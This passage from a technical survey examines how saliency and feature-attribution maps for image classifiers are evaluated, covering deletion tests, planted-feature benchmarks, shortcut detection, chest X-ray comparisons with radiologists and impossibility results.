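Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did roughly this for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They drew maps with several methods and ran deletion tests with four ways of removing a patch. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any test scan. A third filling was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, doesn't alter the scan and instead makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

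| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients across its layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black filling, every method scored about the same as a random order, probably because a few impossible values ruin the prediction wherever they are. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random with black filling and clearly better with attention masking. A researcher who tried only black filling might have concluded that none of the maps were informative.

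Poolpol and colleagues say that the rankings depend strongly on the filling, but Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the first two places with every filling. The gaps between those two are well within the margins of error. The test set had only 116 scans and the network was right on 57% of them, so small differences mean little.

The researchers also found that part of a method's advantage can come from being given the class to explain. Plain attention maps are the same for every class. To remove this advantage, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area under attention masking, where lower is better, then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for a plain attention map from the last layer. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of map therefore partly measures whether a method was given the class.

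### What a removal test should report

Software now makes these tests easy to run. Quantus, the toolkit with the shift test from an earlier section, also includes measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. But the user still has to choose a test that suits the map. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, used one of the toolkit's faithfulness measures for tabular data. For maps like Grad-CAM's, they deleted whole regions instead, because deleting single pixels doesn't suit maps made of coarse blocks. They report several measures because, they argue, each one favours some families of methods over others.

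Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions, though no professional body has adopted it. Researchers who follow it would report the exact output that the map explains, what counts as a feature, whether the scores keep their signs, what represents an absent feature, and how many samples and random seeds they used. They would also report the result of a randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

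A study could follow the checklist and still report a removal test that readers can't interpret. One of the checklist's examples gives an insertion area of 0.74 for an image classifier's map, but doesn't give the starting image or the area for a random order. In the four-patch photograph above, random orders average 0.625, so 0.74 would be fairly good. But for a network that recognises most objects from a small share of their pixels, random orders might score higher than 0.74.

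The experiments in this section suggest what else a report of a removal test needs:

- what filled the holes, and whether the ranking of methods survives a different filling
- whether the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels went first, and how many went at each step
- whether the score was for the predicted class or the correct one
- whether the researchers retrained the network, and how many times
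- the results for random pixels, for random regions as compact as the map's, and for an edge detector
- how much the results varied between images, as well as their average

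## Do the maps find the right features when the answer is known?

Removal tests have no known answer to check the maps against, because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network uses. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a feature in the data and training a network on a task that requires it, as Safaei and colleagues did with their corner patch and Yona and Greenfeld did with their custom tasks. It is hard to prove, though, that the network uses the planted feature and little else.

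### Leaving the network no other choice

Suppose a cancer centre stamps a watermark on its X-rays. A network could use the watermark to predict cancer, but it could also use the tumours, so we can't tell whether a map that highlights a tumour is right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity in three steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species. Keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the labels have nothing to do with the birds.
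2. Alter every image whose new label is "positive", for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network on the result.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 that is 50%, and the chance of such a network classifying at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network that does this well must be using the alteration.

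The model may also be using the absence of the alteration, since a missing watermark is good evidence for "negative". Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where the alteration could appear as part of the correct region. They add up the absolute scores inside this region and argue that at r = 0.5 the sum should be nearly 100% of the map's total.

They trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of random pixels. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The average pixel inside the region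 therefore scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside it. SHAP's maps were informative, but they still put a lot of highlighting on the bird.

The maps often revealed a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction. LIME, for instance, can cover up a watermark and measure how the prediction changes, but it can't easily add one.

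The 100% target is too strict, though. High accuracy proves that the network uses the alteration, but the network's logit can still depend on other things. Take the model

f = 10w + 0.1(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅₀)

where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and each b is a detail of the bird with a value between −1 and 1. The details add up to at most 5, so they never change the answer and the model is always right. But the weights of the details also add up to 5, so a perfectly correct gradient map gives the watermark only 10/15, or 67%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other features could distract their networks, but they judge the distraction by the errors it causes, and here it causes none.

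Another experiment raised r, which made the birds informative again. Under the Shapley value, the planted feature in a near-perfect network should then get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or at least 80% at r = 0.7. Many maps fell outside the allowed range. With SHAP, the planted feature's share fell as r rose, as expected, for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

### The same picture, two networks

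An alternative is to ask only whether a feature matters more to one network than to another. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each one needed:

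| Network | Whole image | Scene replaced by grey | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene gives no information about which object is present. A network that ignored the objects could only guess, with 10% accuracy, so the first network must have used them to reach 91.1%.

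The object should therefore score much higher in the first network's maps than in the second's. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided Backpropagation tended to give similar scores for both networks, as we would expect from a method that ignores the later layers.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful a pasted dog was for naming the scene. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut the accuracy for bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely, while the other saliency methods' scores changed much less.

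This version has a weaker guarantee because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a network could always identify the scene from the background alone, however informative the dog is. The effect of removing the dog is some evidence that the network used it, but the network was trained only on bamboo forests with dogs, so the effect may also come from the image being unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer failure in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, where each animal always had its own kind of background. The correct map was supposed to highlight only the background, but a network trained on this data could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both.

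In a third test, Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the logits were almost the same as before. They expected the attribution scores in that area to stay about the same. The gradient and Grad-CAM did reasonably well, but most other methods raised the scores noticeably in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim take this as a reason to question multiplying a map by the input.

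However, a feature can leave the output unchanged because its effects cancel. In f = 2a − b, raising a by 1 and b by 2 leaves f unchanged, but the gradient × input scores correctly change by +2 for a and −2 for b. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so they would count the new highlight as a mistake. The gradient passes this test because it is the same everywhere in a linear model. The comparison between the object and scene networks is better evidence.

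### Choosing between objects in one picture

In a photograph with a single large object, a method can do well by always highlighting the centre. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) instead uses a task where the right place to highlight depends on a question. Its computer-generated images show three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. If the question is "What colour is the small metal cube?", the map should highlight that cube, and a question about another object in the same image should move the highlight to that object. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single target and 100,000 more complex ones, such as those that require counting or comparing objects.

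One of their scores is the share of the map's total relevance that falls on the target. The other takes as many top-ranked pixels as the target contains and measures how many fall on it. Neither score requires the map to cover the whole object, since the network may need only part of it. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods with these scores, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons.

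This design has an advantage over removal and randomization tests because it uses the original network and unaltered images. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the network used only the target. To pick out the small metal cube, the network has to distinguish it from the other objects, so a map that assigns some relevance to a large metal cube beside it could be correct.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what the network used instead of assuming it. They designed 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and rendered 50,000 training images. They can render any test bird again without its beak, for example, and record how far the logit falls. A good map should give high scores to the parts whose removal lowers the logit most.

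This test removes parts of the bird without producing images unfamiliar to the network, because the training images included birds with missing parts. Each of those birds was labelled with every species that matched its remaining parts. The researchers used the dataset to assess 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

Removing one part at a time can still miss parts that substitute for each other, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes each part acts separately, which may not be true of real networks. They also use a second test, which gives a map full credit if it highlights every part in at least one set that is enough to identify the species. Other tests penalise maps that highlight too much.

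### A digit in one half and a square in the other

The plain gradient has done fairly well in many of the tests so far. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) examined the assumption behind this method, that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

They started with a variant of ROAR. They kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on those and measured its accuracy. Then they did the same with the k% with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If the assumption holds, the difference should be positive. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-category version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%, which means the pixels the gradient ranked lowest were more useful for classifying the images than the ones it ranked highest.

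The difference was consistently positive for adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. With 20% of the pixels kept, for example, the difference was about −5 percentage points for an ordinary DenseNet121 and about 15 for an adversarially trained one.

These results share ROAR's weaknesses, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where they knew which half of each image mattered. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top or bottom half, with equal probability, and a square crossed by diagonal lines in the other half. The digit determines the class, and the square is the same for both classes.

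The networks were 99.99% accurate, and setting the half of each image with the square to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient highlighted both that half and the half with the digit.

Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because the digit appears in that half in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they tested a version with the digit always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the top half. They also ruled out leftover randomness from before training as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. Integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and covering patches of the image all showed the same leakage. In some cases, LRP highlighted only the square.

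### Is the leaked gradient wrong?

A smaller version of the task shows where the leakage comes from. The input is ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, 1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is equally large at all of the first five positions and zero at the last five. This solution has the widest possible margin between the classes, which is what training leads to if it converges.

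For these inputs, the solution adds up the first five numbers. If the input starts (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the gradient for those five numbers is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't show where the signal is.

The gradient is still accurate, since raising any of the first five numbers would raise the output by the same amount. The mistake is to read the effect of a change as a contribution. Gradient × input avoids that mistake here by attributing the output entirely to the second number, which works because the other positions are exactly 0. In BlockMNIST, the half without the digit contains a square, so its pixels aren't all 0. This may explain why integrated gradients failed there despite multiplying by the input.

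Shah and colleagues agree that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that someone who sees a highlight on the square will conclude that the square influenced the prediction.

### Why adversarial training helps

Adding up the numbers is easy to attack. If an attacker can change each number by 0.35, they can lower all five and bring the sum from 1 down to −0.75, which reverses the prediction. A robust network has to ignore small values, and Shah and colleagues describe one that does. Apart from a constant factor, it computes

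f = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)]

over the first five positions. Neither ReLU is active unless xᵢ is above 1/3 or below −1/3. Under the same attack, the signal falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while each of the other four numbers becomes −0.35 and contributes −0.05. The total is 0.75, so the prediction is still right. Without an attack, only the signal's ReLU is active, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. When they trained a network against attacks of this size, its gradient did highlight just the signal.

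They prove that this classifier's gradient finds the signal, but only conjecture that adversarial training leads to this classifier. They state the conjecture for attacks of nearly 0.5. With five positions, it can't be exactly right there, because the output under attack already drops to zero at 0.4. The idea that robustness requires ignoring small values is more convincing than the particular formula.

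On BlockMNIST, adversarial training stopped leakage in the gradient and in the other methods, except for LRP on a ResNet. But it improves the maps by changing the network, so the new maps can't explain a network that is already deployed. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ordinary images in the photo and clothing experiments.

### When the answer key describes the data

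Many benchmarks take the correct answer from the rule that generated the data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this for tables with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the class. The paper introduces a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient to emphasise directions that are common among the gradients of the training examples, then multiplies by the input's distance from the average. Katakam measured how much of each method's score went to features that had no effect on the class:

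| Method | Linear rule | Curved rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

A method that gave every feature the same score would get 0.75 in the first two columns and 0.70 in the third. LIME does well on the linear rule because it fits a linear model, but it comes last on the other two rules.

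These figures may be weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. Katakam added noise when assigning the classes, and reports that the network still classified 100% of its training data correctly, against 84% to 92% of new data. The network must have memorized some of the noise, possibly by using the irrelevant features. If so, a faithful map should assign those features some importance, and a method that filters them out would look more faithful than it is. Katakam excludes new examples that the network misclassified, because it may have used other features for them, but it may also have done so for the examples it classified correctly. On two real datasets, a ROAR test found almost no difference between the five methods, and AGOP-IxG came last on one of them.

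*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same criticism of several earlier benchmarks for tabular data. Their answer keys don't depend on the model, so they may not match what it does. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that an answer key can be trusted only if the model is handcrafted. If the model is f = 2a − b, for instance, we can read the weights and know exactly what it computes. But an attribution method may behave differently on a large trained network.

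The mismatch is greatest for suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label but help a model cancel out noise, like the twelve uninformative features in the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two image benchmarks designed around such variables, one with shapes made of four blocks hidden in background noise and the other with artificial lesions in brain scans. In the first, only the pixels of the shape count as important. This standard makes sense for finding the shape or lesion, but a map scores lower if it correctly shows that the network used the background.

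### From planted features to natural ones

Outlines that people draw around objects in real photographs test only plausibility, so they don't solve this problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. Relying on the background would therefore help the network little, though the paper still has to assume that the network doesn't do so.

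Planted features may also be easier to find than natural ones. Yang and Kim reasonably argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, but a method that passes may still fail the harder test, so a failure is more informative than a pass. When Zhou and colleagues made a watermark smaller, SHAP gave it a smaller share of the score even though the networks still depended on it. This matters because people want maps to reveal faint artefacts that nobody has noticed.

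The researchers recommend that, before using a saliency method on a real network, developers train a similar network that has to use a known feature and check that the map highlights it. If developers suspect that hospital watermarks are affecting a diagnosis, they can add faint watermarks to the images themselves. They should also check the map for an image without the watermark.

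## Do saliency maps help people find faults in a model?

Saliency maps have exposed faults that accuracy figures did not show. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns in an image and scores the summary with a linear model. They tested both image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two ranked photographs of horses above other photographs almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

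The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, but the network's prediction did not change. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. This evidence does not depend on LRP being reliable. That matters for the network too, because its map came from LRP-α2β1, which Sixt and colleagues later found to produce nearly the same map for every class in other networks.

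Researchers call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault and checked whether saliency maps revealed them:

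| Fault | How they created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Every bird on sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
| Mislabelled training images | Flipped 10% of the labels | Little visible change |
| Re-initialized weights | Randomized VGG16 from the last layer down | Little change at first for modified backpropagation methods |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other images | Often little visible change |

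The network trained on the altered backgrounds was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

They also used a more lenient standard, which weighted the ideal map by the map of the background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this standard, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But an edge detector would probably score well too, because most of the background's edges stay the same when an animal appears in front of it.

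For the mislabelled images, the researchers compared maps from a network trained on the wrong label with maps from one trained on the right label. Their structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99. This is unsurprising, because a map shows where the evidence is, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same place. The network may also not have learned some of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%, and if that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network could have learned as few as a third of them. An unchanged map would be accurate for the images whose wrong labels it didn't learn.

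A heatmap's appearance can be misleading, because two maps can look alike even when they rank the pixels in unrelated orders. In the test on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers drew gradient maps of the same pictures of clothes with a network trained on clothes and with networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The maps' SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, was between 0.57 and 0.70, but their rank correlation was within 0.003 of zero.

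### What people did with the maps

The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and a saliency map for each photograph. Then they rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are some of the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
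|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the models with re-initialized weights and those given unfamiliar inputs. For every fault except the spurious background, they mainly cited the model's wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps.

The maps seem to have influenced people more when the fault was a spurious background. With each method, most participants said that the map had not highlighted what they expected. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower than for the sound model, though some people still recommended the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people using the maps failed to identify defective models, but these ratings suggest that the maps raised doubts.

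Everyone in the study saw a map, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without one. The researchers also point out that the task may have made wrong predictions easy to spot. People who can't judge the predictions themselves might rely more on the maps.

### A cue that nobody suspects

A developer may not know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer checking a network that detects knee arthritis. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

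They recreated the problem with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In each case they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

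They then compared maps by SSIM. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map of only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the faulty and normal networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
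| Normal network, tagged image: similarity to a map of only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row describes an engineer who suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it. The maps highlight the tag. The second row describes an engineer who sees only untagged images. A high score means the faulty network's maps look normal, as they mostly do with Guided Backpropagation. The maps from the other three methods differ more from normal ones, but an engineer with only one network has no normal map to compare them with.

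The scores in the third row measure false alarms, and they are not far below those in the first. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag-only map better (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can suggest that a network depends on the tag when it does not. However, a tag-only map is blank almost everywhere, so shared blank areas may account for some of the similarity.

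None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to researchers who knew about it.

The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. A control group saw only the predictions. The rest also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named. Their median ratings for the faulty model, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

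| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad users rated the faulty model lower than the normal one, with a median of 3 compared with 4. But a 3 is not a clear rejection, and the warning didn't lower it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model.

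### Why a known cue is easier to find

A saliency map covers only one image. Suppose a network's output for "before puberty" is 10t + h, where t is 1 if the X-ray has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and h depends on the bones. On an X-ray without a tag, gradient × input gives the tag an attribution of 0, although a tag would raise the output by 10.

A user who suspects that the network relies on the tag can choose images that contain it and make saliency maps for the class associated with it, as the 2022 study advises. Otherwise, the user has to come across a tagged image by chance. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged photograph 89% of the time, but if only one in a hundred has it, the chance is 10%. The user must then notice that the map highlights the tag and realise that the network shouldn't be using that part of the picture.

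Some saliency methods can highlight the place where a cue would be even when the cue is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained with a small white marker in the top left corner of every car photograph. On images with the marker, the highest score fell on the marker's position 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the marker, it still fell there 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook recommends Grad-CAM for this reason, but adds that such tools help "only if you know to check". Someone who doesn't know to check could mistake a highlight in an empty corner for a glitch.

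Grad-CAM doesn't always help people find a model's faults. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a red patch when telling sheep from cows. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map didn't reveal why. A search for the training images that had most influenced the mistake ranked a sheep with the red patch first, and a map of that image's influence highlighted the patch.

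*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view of unknown cues. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation can detect them, and argues that some may be effective. But a person still has to notice what the explanation reveals.

### Searching many maps at once

People can easily miss a fault that is visible in the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC without noticing that their neural network also relied on an artefact. The network needed square images, so they had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

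They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine each group. It found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. One group highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of the sport, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. For aeroplanes, the groups drew attention to the blue strips. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

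*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) presents a method for finding cues that are rare or change position from image to image, which are hard to find by looking at single maps. The method divides each image into meaningful regions, such as objects, and records each region's average saliency in a table. The paper reports that these tables revealed shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them.

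These methods reduce the problem of choosing the right image, but they can only find cues that the maps highlight. They would probably miss a cue such as a blurred background if no map highlighted it.

### Do the maps agree with radiologists?

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to locate disease, although the methods were not designed for this. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays. One set of X-rays showed pneumothorax, where air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the other showed pneumonia. The score they used, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if a map ranks every pixel in the marked area of disease above every pixel outside it:

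| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked areas in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease significantly better than the average map, which is the same for every patient. XRAI uses integrated gradients to score regions instead of single pixels. Although it was the best method for locating disease, it failed the randomization test on both datasets, so it was not clearly sensitive to what the network had learned.

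Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax data and compared the maps. The average SSIM ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. Maps from two normal networks can therefore differ as much as those from the faulty and normal networks in the hospital-tag experiment, so an unusual map is weak evidence of a fault. However, the two networks may have relied on different evidence, in which case accurate maps should differ.

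Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with human experts at locating ten conditions. Two radiologists marked the correct areas, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well people could do. The researchers measured overlap, the area two markings share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, how often a map's highest-scoring pixel, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the correct area.

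Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small or complex shapes, probably partly because a Grad-CAM map has only 14 × 14 squares. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each square is about 143 pixels wide. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

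A network can be very accurate even when its saliency map misses the target. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUROC was 0.969, where 1 means that it ranks every X-ray with a device above every X-ray without one. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.357, compared with above 0.9 for the radiologists.

### A bad map or a network that looks elsewhere?

A saliency map can be accurate even if it overlaps poorly with a radiologist's marking. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax. A network could use the tube to predict the disease, but much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. An accurate map would then highlight the tube and get a low overlap score.

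Saporta and colleagues point out that the same low score could occur when a network relies on the lung but the map fails to show it. They call this the "nightmare scenario" because people might reject a good network over a bad map. The map and the network could also both be at fault. The comparison with radiologists can't distinguish between these cases, so Saporta and colleagues advise against using saliency maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of the image.

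Good overlap between a map and the diseased area is also ambiguous. For pneumonia, the average of other patients' markings scored 0.465 without using the network or the patient's X-ray. A map could match the diseased area in the same way even if the network was relying on a tube in the X-ray.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on what a map highlights by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. If a map highlights a chest tube, researchers can remove the tube from the X-ray, add one to a healthy patient's X-ray, and see how the predictions change. Editing an image may change a network's predictions for other reasons, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had good evidence against this because removing the tag and adding it had opposite effects, and removing it barely affected the other classifier.

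Another option is to build a network whose predictions can be explained without a separate saliency method. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies chest X-rays patch by patch. Its AUROC on the ten conditions in Saporta and colleagues' dataset was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network.

### Have newer clinical studies changed the picture?

Some recent results are much more favourable. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The highest point of the map fell on the lesion 91% of the time.

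However, the radiologists had already seen each image once, which could account for some of the improvement. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used a similar procedure with six intensive-care doctors. They diagnosed each X-ray without help, then immediately looked at it again with the software's heatmaps and gave a final diagnosis. Any change in diagnosis could come from the second look as well as from the heatmap.

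These studies also measure how well doctors diagnose patients, not how well they spot a faulty model. A map that highlights a tumour can help with diagnosis even if it would never show that the network relied on a hospital tag. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives people a saliency map with each abnormality score for X-rays of the arm and shoulder. It states that the map will let them judge whether the AI used the appropriate part of the image, but the earlier experiments give reason to doubt this.

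To measure what the map adds, a study needs a group of doctors who see only the model's prediction. Arun and colleagues cite one such study, on eye disease in people with diabetes, in which the maps gave no improvement over the predictions alone. A study of whether doctors can find faults would also have to give some of them a model with a planted fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their 200 participants.

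## Can any attribution method be reliable for every model?

The earlier tests found faults in particular methods on particular networks, which leaves open whether a better method could avoid them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the scores from any complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, may be no better than guessing for working out how a model behaves near an input.

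### One score, two opposite slopes

Here are two models with a single input:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The second model, h, rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Suppose we explain the output at x = 1 using a baseline of 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this change, and there is only one score, so it is 1 for both models. Integrated gradients gives this score for h by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of h.

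Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, one hypothesis might be that a small increase in x raises the output, and the other that it lowers it. A test is any rule, possibly with some randomness, that picks a hypothesis based on the attribution scores. In this example, its specificity is the probability that it picks "raises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks "lowers" when that is true. Each probability is taken for the model where it is lowest.

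Suppose a rule answers "raises" 70% of the time when it sees a score of 1. It is then right about f 70% of the time and right about h 30% of the time. Whatever percentage we choose, the two figures add up to 100%, so

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the scores also reaches 1.

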